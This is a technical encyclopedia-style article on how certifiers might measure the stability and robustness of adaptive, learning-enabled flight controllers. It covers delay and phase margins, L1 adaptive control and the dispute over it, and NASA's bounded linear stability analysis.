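# Metrics for certifying learning-enabled autonomous control

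## What must a certifier know about a controller that learns?

Metrics for certifying learning-enabled control are numbers used in place of a direct demonstration that a machine can do its job. A learning-enabled controller has some settings learned from data, either before it enters service or while it operates. Engineers have built such controllers for aircraft, road vehicles and robots. To approve one, an authority needs grounds for believing that the vehicle will stay under control. Engineers have standard measurements for conventional controllers, most of which assume that the controller's settings don't change. Researchers have not yet settled which measurements could work for a controller that learns, and most of the work on this problem comes from flight control.

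### The control loop and its properties

A control system consists of a controller and a plant, the engineers' word for the physical system under control. Take an autopilot that keeps an aircraft's wings level. A gust tips the aircraft two degrees to the right. A sensor measures the bank angle, the controller compares it with the commanded angle of zero, and an actuator moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, to roll the aircraft back. Then the sensor measures again, many times a second. Because the plant's response returns to the controller as its next input, engineers speak of a closed loop. The state of the plant is a snapshot of the quantities that determine how it will move next, here the bank angle and the roll rate. For many purposes a linear model is good enough:

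ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u lists the actuator commands. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how it responds to commands.

A loop is stable if, after a disturbance, the plant returns to its earlier condition or settles close to it. In an unstable loop, each correction overshoots by more than the last, or the plant drifts away. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that the rules for large civil aircraft describe stability by behaviour that a test pilot can observe. After a push away from its trim speed (the speed at which it flies steadily), the aircraft must return to within a stated percentage of that speed, and quick oscillations must die out.

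A control loop is robust if it keeps its stability and performance when the plant or its surroundings differ from the engineers' model. No loop is robust against everything, so a claim of robustness needs a list of the changes it covers, such as a specific amount of extra weight or computer delay. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, cites the crash of NASA's X-15 research aircraft as an example of a lack of robustness undermining stability.

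Performance is how well the control loop follows its commands. Engineers measure how fast the plant responds, how far it overshoots and what error remains after it settles. An autopilot that takes a minute to level the wings may be stable and robust but too slow to use on the approach to a runway.

Controllability means that some sequence of commands can bring the plant to a given state. It is a property of the plant and its actuators, so learning cannot supply it. If an actuator jams, some states may become unreachable, and every controller, adaptive or otherwise, is limited to those that remain. Some states that no command can influence settle by themselves. Engineers call these stabilisable, and they do less harm than an uncontrollable state that grows.

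### From fixed gains to learning in flight

In the simplest kind of controller, engineers set the gains during design and never change them. Gains are the multipliers that turn a measured error into a command, and engineers choose them for a design point, meaning a particular aircraft at a particular speed, altitude and weight. The gains fit the aircraft less well away from that point.

The usual remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers design a set of gains for each of many flight conditions and store them in a table, and the flight computer looks up the right set from the measured airspeed, altitude and configuration. According to *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a survey from NASA's Ames Research Center, this poses no special problem for approval because the controller is an ordinary fixed one at each constant flight condition. Engineers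 can check it there by simulation and flight test. But the table cannot cover every kind of damage to the aircraft, because nobody can list in advance every way a wing or control surface might fail.

Jacklin calls gain scheduling a form of partial adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues exclude it from adaptive systems because a table lookup responds to the flight condition, not to how well the controller is performing. Their usage suits a certifier better because every gain that a schedule can use in flight is already in the table before takeoff.

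A neural network that engineers train and then freeze raises a different difficulty. Such a network computes its output by passing weighted sums of its inputs through simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a fuel gauge from Goodrich and Barron Associates. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond nonlinearly, so the conventional gauge uses a very large table to convert sensor signals to fuel levels. The two companies instead trained a network on examples from the detailed fuel-system model that normally fills the table. They checked the network against separate data during training, proved bounds on its behaviour between the test points, and then fixed the weights. The network needed much less computing than the table.

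After that, the gauge behaves like any other fixed algorithm, with two complications. The training data must contain all of the intended behaviour, since nothing else defines it. And because nobody can read the requirements from the weights, the only way to trace the network to its requirements is to show that it behaves as specified across its inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the developer must show that the learning mechanism is off, so that the network cannot accidentally start adapting in service.

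An adaptive controller goes on changing its parameters in operation, in response to its own measured performance. Wilkinson and colleagues call a system fully adaptive if it does this continuously and partially adaptive if it does so only periodically. (Jacklin's "partial" control, the scheduled kind, falls outside both.) In the common model-reference design, the flight computer runs a simulated ideal response, the reference model, beside the real aircraft. The difference between the two is an error e, and an adaptive law turns it into a correction to each parameter or weight w. At each step k,

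w(k+1) = w(k) + Δw, with Δw = f(e)

where the function f depends on the learning method. The adaptation gain, written Γ, sets how large a change a given error produces. With a small Γ the controller may adapt too late to save a damaged aircraft. With a large one it adapts quickly, and Jacklin reports that the tracking error then often breaks into fast oscillation, especially when the sensors are noisy. Some designs correct the controller's gains directly in this way, while others first estimate the aircraft's changed aerodynamics and calculate new gains from the estimate.

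A certifier cannot know in advance what settings an adaptive controller will use. Engineers can predict how a fixed controller will perform from the aircraft's configuration and the conditions, but for an adaptive one they also need to know everything it has learned up to that moment. Some military programmes have accepted this. Wilkinson and colleagues list the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb from Boeing, among the production uses of adaptive control, but they knew of no commercial aircraft that used it. Nguyen reported in January 2018 that no authority had yet certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace.

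### Gain, phase and delay margins

For a fixed linear controller, engineers can say how far the loop is from instability. If an engineer cut the loop open at one point and fed in a sine wave, the wave would pass through the controller and the plant and return with a different size and a lag. Negative feedback subtracts the returning signal, so a lag of half a cycle, or 180 degrees, makes the signal reinforce the original wave instead of opposing it. If the wave also returns at full size, the closed loop sustains an oscillation without any outside input.

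The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. If a wave returns at half its size at the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees, the gain margin is 2. Engineers usually express this factor in decibels, as 20 log₁₀ of its value, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the total to 180 degrees at the crossover frequency, where the wave returns at its original size.

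Delay in a computer or a sensor also adds lag, and more of it at higher frequencies. The longest extra delay that the loop tolerates is the time-delay margin:

time-delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency in radians per second

A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians. At a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s it allows 0.785/3 = 0.26 seconds of additional delay. The same 45 degrees at 10 rad/s allows only 0.08 seconds, so a phase margin says little about tolerance to delay until one knows how fast the loop is. (A loop with several crossover frequencies has a delay margin for each, and the smallest one counts.)

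A small example shows how the three quantities move together. Suppose that the autopilot commands a roll rate equal to k times the error in bank angle, that the aircraft follows the command perfectly, and that the measurement arrives 0.1 seconds late. The bank angle φ then obeys

dφ/dt = k [φ_command − φ(t − 0.1)]

The crossover frequency of this loop equals k. Integrating roll rate into bank angle adds 90 degrees of lag at every frequency, and the delay adds the rest. The lag reaches 180 degrees at 15.7 rad/s, so the loop becomes unstable when k reaches 15.7.

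| Gain k (per second) | Gain margin | Phase margin | Time-delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 (14.4 dB) | 73° | 0.42 s |
| 6 | 2.6 (8.4 dB) | 56° | 0.16 s |
| 12 | 1.3 (2.3 dB) | 21° | 0.03 s |

If the controller raises its own gain k from 3 to 12 to respond faster, the delay margin falls from 0.42 seconds to 0.03, and a measurement made at the start of the flight is no longer correct. Jacklin writes that gain and phase margins have no meaning for a controller that changes its gains as it flies. That is a little stronger than his own evidence, because he also notes that engineers can compute margins one point at a time in simulation, and perhaps in flight while the controller is holding steady. Each of those margins describes the system at only one moment, and defining a margin for the system as it changes takes other methods.

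Engineers usually require a gain margin of at least 6 dB and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. *MIL-F-9490D, Military Specification* (1975), the US Air Force's general specification for the flight control systems of its piloted aircraft, requires these margins within the normal range of operating speeds, for motions faster than 0.06 cycles per second but slower than the airframe's first bending or twisting vibration. For slower motions it requires only 4.5 dB and 30 degrees. For structural vibrations it requires 8 dB and 60 degrees, because models and tests are less accurate at high frequency. At the aircraft's limit airspeed, the 6 dB and 45 degree requirements drop to 4.5 dB and 30 degrees. The margins apply to decreases as well as increases, because an airframe that is unstable without its controller can go out of control when the gain falls as well as when it rises. In the example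 above, a gain of 6 meets both of the usual requirements and a gain of 12 meets neither.

These figures lie in the range that had worked in earlier aircraft programmes, and were meant to absorb errors in the mathematical model, the effects of manufacture and wear, and mistakes in maintenance. The specification settled on 6 dB for an aircraft standing still, though one published recommendation was 12 dB. A contractor could also propose different margins based on an analysis of the likely variations, as long as those margins were at least half the standard values. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced the 1975 document and referred designers of new aircraft to an industry standard, SAE-AS94900. By contrast, Wilkinson and colleagues found no gain or phase margins in the US civil regulations and advisory material on control characteristics.

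### Certification and its missing yardstick

Certification links a requirement to evidence through a method that the authority accepts. In the United States, the requirements for large aircraft are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 25.1309 sets the level of safety that aircraft systems must reach and requires a safety assessment. The FAA publishes advisory circulars that identify acceptable ways to meet a requirement without ruling out others. For software, the accepted method in 2008 was DO-178B, a standard from RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. A manufacturer that follows the standard produces evidence such as plans, written requirements, test cases and test results. RTCA issued a revised version, DO-178C, in 2011.

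Jacklin condensed the DO-178B guidelines into twenty-five topics and judged six of them harder to satisfy for an adaptive controller than for a conventional one. Four cover what the software must achieve and how it will be checked: the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. The other two, the overall certification plan and the records of the software's development, are harder largely because the first four are. Source code, problem reports and configuration records are no harder for an adaptive controller.

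Some developers had argued that adaptive software could satisfy every guideline by existing methods. Jacklin concedes that a developer could produce all the documents, but objects that DO-178B contains no metrics for judging whether the requirements and test plans in them are adequate. The FAA and a designated engineering representative, an engineer who works out the certification process with the agency, must make that judgement. They can judge a conventional controller against familiar margins and decades of approved aircraft, but they had neither for an adaptive one. They could therefore receive complete paperwork and still be unable to say whether the tests were enough.

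It is hard to write a test that checks whether a controller learns the right values, as Jacklin shows with a single artificial neuron that has six weighted inputs and one output. Determining the six weights requires at least six independent sets of inputs. Two accelerometers on the same wing that measure the same acceleration are not independent, and neither is an input that the designer has built from the others. Without enough independent inputs, many different sets of weights may produce the same output, so there are no true values against which a test can measure the error in the weights.

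Good control also removes the information that learning depends on. As the aircraft settles on its target, the error and the corrections shrink towards zero, whether or not the weights are right. If the algorithm keeps running, it may start fitting tiny control movements to sensor noise, and the weights can drift. Designers can add a deliberate disturbance to give the algorithm something to learn from, which makes flight less steady, or they can switch learning off when the error is small. Engineers can test either fix fairly easily in simulation, but both are difficult to verify by analysis.

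Mathematical proof avoids some of these problems. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like quantity that is positive everywhere except at the target state and never increases with time:

V(x) > 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0

If such a function exists, the state stays bounded. Jacklin accepts the mathematics but doubts its value as certification evidence. The proof needs a model of the plant for every flight condition of interest, and damage changes the plant. It does not bound how long learning will take, which matters when an aircraft has just lost part of a wing. It also does not measure how close the controller is to instability, so a controller with a large stability margin and one with almost none both pass. Ten years later, Nguyen still described this last problem as unsolved. Jacklin also worries that officials will give little credit to a proof that few engineers can follow.

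Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to provide much of the evidence for certification, since DO-178B already allowed credit for it. The difficulty is the number of cases. Testing three uncertain parameters at five values each takes 5³ = 125 runs (Jacklin's paper mistakenly gives 3⁵ = 243), and testing ten takes nearly ten million. An adaptive controller adds its learned parameters to the airspeeds, altitudes and weights that any flight controller must handle. Search programs can find problems faster by steering the runs towards dangerous combinations, but a search that finds no problems does not prove that there are none.

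Wilkinson and colleagues put more faith in analysis. They concluded that testing alone was not enough, because learned parameters are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many settings, and a tester who does not know what the controller has learned cannot say what output to expect. They proposed setting limits at the level of the whole system before anyone writes software. These limits would confine each learned parameter to a range within which engineers have proved stability and controllability, and specify what happens when a parameter leaves it. They thought this would fit within the existing regulations. Jacklin's objection still applies, though. To make the verification manageable, they needed a way to divide the learned settings into a finite number of classes and a way to measure how much of that space the checks had covered, and in 2016 they knew of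 no technique for either. Somebody also has to decide how much stability the permitted range should guarantee, which again requires a number.

A manufacturer can show competence directly by having the aircraft fly the task while test pilots judge whether it stays within stated tolerances. This evidence is convincing, but only for the conditions of those flights and, if the controller is adaptive, for the settings it had learned by then. The manufacturer can instead argue from metrics, which cover many more conditions, including ones too dangerous to fly. That argument depends on the metrics being related to success at the task. Years of service with conventional controllers established that link for the 6 dB and 45 degree margins, but civil aviation has no comparable record with adaptive controllers. Nguyen therefore wants simulations and flight tests to validate any new metric before certifiers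 rely on it. Those tests would have to compare how well high-scoring and low-scoring controllers fly the task.

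## How can a stability margin be defined for a controller that changes itself?

The point-by-point method that Jacklin mentions gets margins from an adaptive controller by freezing its gains at many instants of a simulated flight and computing the margins of each fixed loop. Even if none of them falls below 6 dB and 45 degrees, the controller may be less safe than a conventional one with the same margins, because a system that is stable at every frozen instant can still diverge.

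### When frozen margins mislead

The classic example comes from the mathematicians Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe, who published it in 1960. Two quantities obey ẋ = A(t)x, where the entries of the matrix A change with time:

first row: −1 + 1.5 cos²t and 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t

second row: −1 − 1.5 sin t cos t and −1 + 1.5 sin²t

A frozen system is stable if the eigenvalues of its matrix all have negative real parts. Here the diagonal entries always add up to −0.5 and the determinant is always 0.5, so the eigenvalues are always −0.25 ± 0.66i and every frozen system is stable. Yet substitution confirms that x₁ = e^(t/2) cos t and x₂ = −e^(t/2) sin t solve the actual equation, and this solution grows 23-fold every 2π seconds.

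The matrix pushes the state outwards along one direction at a rate of 0.5, pulls it inwards perpendicular to that direction at a rate of 1, and turns it clockwise. In a frozen system, the turning soon carries the state out of the growing direction and into the shrinking one, so the state decays overall. In the real system, the growing direction turns clockwise at the same speed as the state, so the state stays in that direction and keeps growing.

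Physical systems behave this way too. Hodel, Whorton and Zhu, in *Stability Metrics for Simulation and Flight-Software Assessment and Monitoring of Adaptive Control*, a paper from Auburn University, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Ohio University, give two cases. One is a playground swing. The child pumps it by moving up and down, which changes the effective length L of the pendulum by up to 0.2 metres either side of 3 metres. The authors froze the length at ten values. Each time they got an ordinary damped pendulum, with an infinite gain margin and a phase margin between 9.8 and 13.8 degrees. The correct equation for the angle θ has an extra term:

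θ̈ + [2L̇/L + c/(mL²)] θ̇ + (g/L) sin θ = 0

Here m is the mass, c the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. Freezing the length sets L̇ to zero, which removes the term 2L̇/L. That term is negative while the child shortens the pendulum, and it can outweigh the friction. In the simulation, the pumping made the swing unstable. However, no certifier would have accepted its phase margin of 14 degrees. The example therefore shows that a positive frozen margin does not guarantee stability, but not that a loop with a margin of 45 degrees at every instant can fail.

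In the other case, a certifier who relied on frozen analysis would make the opposite error and reject a stable system. An upside-down pendulum stands on a jigsaw that shakes its base up and down by a centimetre each way, 3,000 times a minute. When Hodel and colleagues froze the base's acceleration at ten values, the pendulum fell over at five of them, but it stayed upright in the simulation of the shaking base.

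Frozen analysis has nevertheless worked for aircraft for half a century. Hodel and colleagues attribute this to a proven result that the real system is stable if every frozen system is stable and the parameters change slowly enough. With gain scheduling, the parameters usually do change slowly enough, because airspeed and altitude change slowly compared with the aircraft's response to its controls. With an adaptive controller, they do so only if the adaptation gain Γ is small, but engineers want a large Γ so that the controller can recover quickly from damage.

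### A proof that leaves no room for delay

A controller with one learned number is enough to show what happens as Γ grows. Let x be the error in an aircraft's pitch rate, u the command, and d a constant disturbance, perhaps from a damaged tail, that the controller cannot measure. The controller keeps an estimate w of the disturbance, subtracts it from the command, and raises the estimate while the error is positive:

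ẋ = u + d

u = −kx − w

ẇ = Γx

For a stability proof, take the energy-like function V = x²/2 + (w − d)²/(2Γ). It is zero only when the error is zero and the estimate is right. Its rate of change is

V̇ = x(−kx + d − w) + (w − d)x = −kx²

Since V never increases, x and w stay bounded. V can stop falling only while x is zero, and x can remain zero only if w equals d, so the error converges to zero and the estimate to the true disturbance. The proof holds for a Γ of any size, whether 1 or a million.

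Now compute the margins. The estimate is Γ times the integral of x, so the controller is u = −(k + Γ/s)x, where 1/s stands for integration. The plant integrates once more, which makes the loop

L(s) = (ks + Γ)/s²

The crossover frequency ω_c satisfies ω_c² = [k² + √(k⁴ + 4Γ²)]/2. The phase margin there is arctan(kω_c/Γ), and dividing it by ω_c gives the time-delay margin. For k = 2:

| Γ | Largest error after a unit disturbance | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Time-delay margin |
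|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 76° | 0.65 s |
| 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 35° | 0.17 s |
| 100 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 11° | 0.02 s |

For large Γ the delay margin approaches k/Γ. Faster learning reduces the error to a quarter of its size, but it also reduces the delay margin to a thirtieth. The Lyapunov function doesn't show this loss of delay margin, because V̇ = −kx² doesn't contain Γ. The gain margin doesn't show it either, because this loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any positive factor. Analyzing the loop with w held constant also misses the loss, because the loop is then k/s, which has a phase margin of 90 degrees and a delay margin of 0.79 seconds whatever the value of Γ.

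In a set of lecture slides, Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, blames the X-15 crash on a controller that was stable but not robust. Delay matters in certification because every real control loop has some. Matsutani, Lavretsky and colleagues, from MIT and Boeing, write that an adaptive controller needs guaranteed performance under changes in both gain and delay before anyone can certify it for flight.

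The example is easy to analyse because its adaptive law is linear. If the unknown number θ instead multiplies the state, as an unknown aerodynamic coefficient would, then ẋ = u + θx, the controller subtracts wx, and the law becomes ẇ = Γx². This loop is nonlinear, so it has no transfer function and hence no phase margin, and w changes faster when x is large. The delay margin still makes sense, and an engineer can measure it by adding delay in a simulation. However, it can depend on the manoeuvre, so a measured value covers only the manoeuvres tested.

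### L1 adaptive control

Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao designed a controller whose delay margin does not shrink to zero as Γ grows. They called it L1 adaptive control, after the L1 norm, which measures how much a system can amplify the peak of a signal. Its main addition is a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones.

In the pitch-rate example it works as follows. The command is u = −kx + v, where v is the part that cancels the disturbance. The flight computer runs a predictor, a small model of how the error should evolve if the estimate w is right: ṗ = −kp + v + w. The difference between the real and the predicted error corrects the estimate, ẇ = Γ(x − p). The filter then smooths the estimate before it reaches the actuator:

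v = −C(s)w, with C(s) = a/(s + a)

The filter's bandwidth, a, sets the highest frequency it passes. The estimate can change as fast as the computer allows, but the actuator receives only its low-frequency part.

For k = 2 and a = 5, the delay margins with and without the filter are:

| Γ | Original adaptive law | With L1 predictor and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 s | 0.70 s |
| 10 | 0.17 s | 0.20 s |
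| 100 | 0.02 s | 0.08 s |
| 1,000 | 0.002 s | 0.18 s |
| no limit | 0 | 0.19 s |

With the filter, the margin falls at first as Γ increases, because the estimator runs at about the same speed as the rest of the loop and interferes with it. Once the estimator is much faster, the margin recovers and settles at 0.19 seconds. The filter also leaves an error of 0.11 for a unit disturbance, however large Γ becomes. Only a wider filter would reduce this error, but it would also shorten the delay margin again.

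This stripped-down version has another weakness. At very large Γ it becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1.4 times as strong as the design assumes, which is a gain margin of only 3 dB. The controller in Cao and Hovakimyan, in *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller*, deals with this by estimating the actuator's strength as well. Their theorems cover plants of the form

ẋ = A_m x + b(ωu + θᵀx + σ)

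Here A_m is the behaviour that the designer wants, ω the unknown strength of the actuator, θ a list of unknown constants and σ a changing disturbance. The designer must know the sign of ω and a range for ω, for each element of θ and for σ. The controller must measure the whole state, and the disturbance must not change infinitely fast. The filter has to satisfy

‖H(s)(1 − C(s))‖ × L < 1

In this condition, H is the path from the unknown terms to the state, 1 − C is the share of those terms that the filter does not cancel, and L is the largest possible sum of the absolute values in θ. The bars denote the L1 norm. The condition ensures that the uncancelled share feeds back on itself with a gain below 1.

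Under these assumptions, Cao and Hovakimyan prove that the delay margin of the adaptive loop is at least that of a particular linear loop, provided that Γ and the permitted range of the estimates are large enough:

H_o(s) = C(s)[1 + θᵀH̄(s)]/(1 − C(s))

Here H̄ is the path from the command to the state in the real plant. An engineer can read the phase margin and crossover of this loop from an ordinary frequency plot. The gain margin depends on the range that the designer allows for the estimate of ω. If that range extends to twice the strongest actuator expected, the loop tolerates a doubling of the gain.

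For a simulated robot arm with θ = (2, 2) and ω = 1, the linear loop has a phase margin of 88.1 degrees, or 1.54 radians, at 60 rad/s, which gives a delay margin of 1.54/60 = 0.0256 seconds. The adaptive controller, with Γ set to 500,000, stayed stable with a delay of 0.02 seconds, as the theorem predicts. It also stayed stable with a delay of 0.1 seconds, about four times the bound.

A certifier, however, does not know θ and ω and must assume the worst values in their ranges, which lowers the guaranteed delay margin to 0.005 seconds. Most of that reduction comes from the actuator. The crossover frequency rises in proportion to ω, and the assumed range includes an actuator five times the nominal strength, so the crossover could reach 300 rad/s. Widening the range to get more gain margin therefore shrinks the guaranteed delay margin. Five milliseconds is half a cycle of a computer that updates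 its commands 100 times a second. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but its guarantee here is one-twentieth of a delay that the arm tolerated in simulation.

Later designs change parts of the scheme. Nguyen and Dankowicz (2016), in *Input-Delay Compensation in a Robust Adaptive Control Framework*, add an artificial delay to the predictor to account for the actuator responding late. They prove that the loop then tolerates a range of delays around the assumed one, if the filter is wide enough and Γ is large enough. This helps when the designer knows the delay roughly. Chai, Medagoda and Kayacan (2021), in *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Re-entry*, simulate a returning rocket booster with an L1 controller that has no Γ. The controller recalculates the estimate from the prediction error once per sampling period, and the length of that period takes the place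 of the adaptation gain.

### The dispute over L1 control

Several leading researchers in adaptive control reject the claims for the L1 design. Their most damaging objection is that it ends up not adapting. The pitch-rate example makes this easy to see. When Γ is very large, the predictor matches the real error exactly, so the estimate w equals ẋ + kx − v at every moment. Putting this through the filter and solving for the command gives

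u = −[(k + a) + ka/s] x

This is a fixed proportional-integral controller, one of the oldest designs in engineering. With k = 2 and a = 5 its gains are 7 and 10. The original adaptive law with k set to 7 and Γ to 10 produces the same loop and the same delay margin of 0.19 seconds, with no predictor or filter. (The original law is itself a proportional-integral controller in this example, because the only unknown is a constant.)

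The argument extends to unknowns that multiply the state. When Γ is very large, the estimator measures the combined effect of all the unknown terms, and the controller cancels it without needing their individual values. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, conclude that designers could leave the adaptation out. In a companion paper, *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014), they summarise proofs that, with a zero command and a first-order filter, the L1 controller lets a plant diverge if the fixed controller cannot stabilise it, and converges to the fixed controller whenever the plant stays bounded. They add that conventional adaptive control can stabilise some plants that no fixed linear controller can, so L1 control would give up that advantage.

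Other critics argue that the filter does harm. Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analysed a simple plant with a measurable state and found that inserting the filter into a standard adaptive controller worsened both its performance and its robust stability. *What is L1 adaptive control* adds that published comparisons favouring the L1 design are misleading because they don't show which feature causes the improvement. Filters were already used in adaptive control, and the paper offers an older kind of scheme with good transient behaviour.

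On a University of Illinois web page, Hovakimyan's group calls the critics' claims wrong and links to point-by-point rebuttals. The university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* argues that the design separates estimation from control, so engineers can speed up adaptation without driving the delay margin to zero, and can predict the performance without retuning. An earlier paper, *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture with Guaranteed Transient Performance*, compared the design with a simple high-gain controller. A fixed gain large enough to outweigh the unknown parameter also sets how fast the plant responds, whereas the L1 controller cancels the parameter and lets the designer choose a slower response.

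*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) designs L1 controllers for small electrical grids, so it is not a neutral source. It finds that one published critique of L1 control puts the filter in the wrong place, at the input of the reference model only. But it agrees with the critique that very large adaptation gains produce stiff equations, in which some quantities change thousands of times faster than others. The software that solves these equations can fail or introduce false oscillations. In the pitch-rate example, a Γ of 500,000 would make the estimator oscillate at about 700 rad/s, so the computer would have to update it well over a thousand times a second.

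The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, by Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan, treats the ideal version of one L1 controller as equivalent to a disturbance observer, an established linear design that estimates the total disturbance and subtracts it. The delay margin is indeed non-zero, and in the limit of fast adaptation it is the margin of a fixed linear controller. This helps a certifier, because engineers can check a fixed controller with familiar methods. But it also weakens the case for learning, because the developer must now show that the adaptive version does something the fixed one cannot.

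L1 controllers have also flown. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents the design as a way to get guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) reports flying it on the Rohrs counterexample, a case from the 1980s in which dynamics missing from the designer's model destabilise an adaptive controller. Such a flight can show that the controller copes with a known hazard, but the fixed controller must be flown too to show whether it would have coped equally well.

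### Margins over a short window

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center kept the conventional adaptive law and looked for a way to calculate its stability margins as it learns. *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control* (Nguyen and Boskovic, 2008) describes the method, bounded linear stability analysis, which replaces the nonlinear law with a linear approximation that is valid for a short time.

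The controller adds a correction Wᵀβ to its command, where β is a list of functions of the aircraft's state and W holds the learned weights. The size of β determines how strongly a given error changes the correction. Nguyen and Boskovic average the square of that size over the most recent window of T seconds:

β₀² = (1/T) ∫ βᵀβ dt

Within the window, the correction then changes at a rate of roughly Γβ₀² times the weighted tracking error, plus a bounded remainder. The product Γβ₀² has the same role as Γ in the pitch-rate example. If the adaptation has cancelled the uncertainty in the aircraft's dynamics, the loop is

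G*(s) = [k_p s² + (k_i + Γβ₀² p₂₂)s + Γβ₀² p₁₂]/s³

The fixed gains k_p and k_i act on the error and its integral, and p₁₂ and p₂₂ are constants from the stability proof. The designer knows all these numbers, and the onboard computer can calculate β₀² in flight.

Nguyen and Boskovic applied the formula to a simulated twin-engine aircraft with a quarter of its left wing missing. Over the first five seconds, the phase margin of the pitch loop fell from 64.1 degrees at Γ = 10 to 53.3 at 100, 24.6 at 1,000 and 8.12 at 10,000. Meeting the military specification of 45 degrees required a Γ of at most 212. At that value, the conventional adaptive law no longer oscillated rapidly but made large errors at the start. A hybrid version, which also estimated the aircraft's changed dynamics directly, performed better.

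The method gives an estimate, not the strict bound its name suggests. The derivation assumes a window so short that the error and β hardly change within it. It also relies on inequalities between the rates of change of several coupled quantities, which don't generally imply the same inequalities between the quantities themselves. The estimate's usefulness depends on how well it matches the delays that the real loop tolerates.

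Two later papers provide that comparison, and both use the formula to control the learning itself. At the end of each window the computer measures β₀², solves for the Γ that would give a phase margin of 45 degrees, and uses it in the next window. The NASA group calls this metrics-driven adaptation. In Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar, in *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis to Improve Time-Delay* Margin, the plant is again the transport aircraft with the damaged wing. Their *Application of Bounded Linear Stability Analysis Method for Metrics-Driven Adaptive Control* uses a simpler pitch model, with 30 per cent less damping than the designer expects. In both, the authors added delay to the simulation until the loop became unstable:

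| Plant and adaptation gain | Estimated phase margin | Estimated delay margin | Delay tolerated in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged transport, Γ = 1,000 | 21.5° | 0.04 s | 0.07 s |
| Damaged transport, Γ adjusted | 45° | 0.16 s | 0.22 s |
| Pitch model, Γ = 100 | 4.9° | 0.01 s | 0.07 s |
| Pitch model, Γ adjusted | 45° | 0.48 s | 1.48 s |

The estimate is on the safe side in all four cases and ranks the controllers correctly within each plant, but it differs from the actual limit by a factor of 1.4 to 7. Four cases with one manoeuvre each are too few to show that it is always on the safe side. It is still better than the estimate obtained by holding the weights constant. The paper computed margins that way for the pitch model with Γ = 100, and judged the prediction unusable because it bore no relation to the small delay that the loop could actually tolerate.

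Adjusting Γ reduces performance somewhat. On the damaged transport, the pitch response hardly changed, but the roll and yaw errors grew, mostly at the start, when fast learning is most valuable. No Γ was found that gives a phase margin above 65 degrees, apparently because that is about the margin of the fixed part of the loop without adaptation. On the pitch model, a window of 0.1 seconds changed Γ so often that the weights converged poorly and the phase margin missed its target, while a window of 1.5 seconds worked best. A very long window would average away the first moments after the damage.

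The adjustment rule has a weakness that these simulations did not test. Γ appears in the formula only in the product Γβ₀², so the rule holds the phase margin constant by holding that product constant. In quiet flight β₀² is small, so the rule raises Γ. If the pilot then manoeuvres sharply, β₀² jumps, but the controller keeps the old, high Γ until the current window ends, which on the damaged transport could take 0.65 seconds. The analysis covered only the pitch axis, leaving aircraft with several interacting loops, and tests on a full nonlinear simulation, to later work.

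### Equivalent margins and other distances from instability

A certifier can treat the controller as a black box, which avoids analyzing the equations of the adaptive law. In *A process to obtain robustness metrics for adaptive flight controllers*, Kimbrell, Johnson and colleagues (2009) ran Monte Carlo simulations (many runs with randomly varied conditions) to find where the adaptive controller stops meeting the performance limits for its problem. They then looked for a fixed linear controller whose calculated limits fit those results, and took its gain and phase margins as the worst-case equivalent margins of the adaptive one. They also measured a time-delay margin in flight tests.

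This approach gives certifiers a number in familiar units, and it works for any adaptive law. But the fit is meaningful only if it uses several kinds of failure. Suppose simulations show the pitch-rate controller failing at a delay of 0.17 seconds. A linear loop with a phase margin of 35 degrees and a crossover of 3.5 rad/s fails at that delay, and so does one with 45 degrees and 4.5 rad/s, but only the second would pass the military specification. Runs with different gains and aerodynamics can narrow the choice, though the margin still won't reflect any dangerous combination that the random sampling missed.

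Delay is not the only thing that designers leave out of their models. Singular perturbation theory deals with parts of a system that respond much faster than the rest, such as actuators, and that designers therefore treat as instantaneous. A margin follows if one asks how slow such a part may be before the loop becomes unstable. In the pitch-rate example, an actuator with a time constant ε (the time it takes to complete about 63 per cent of a sudden command) turns the equation of the closed loop into

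εs³ + s² + ks + Γ = 0

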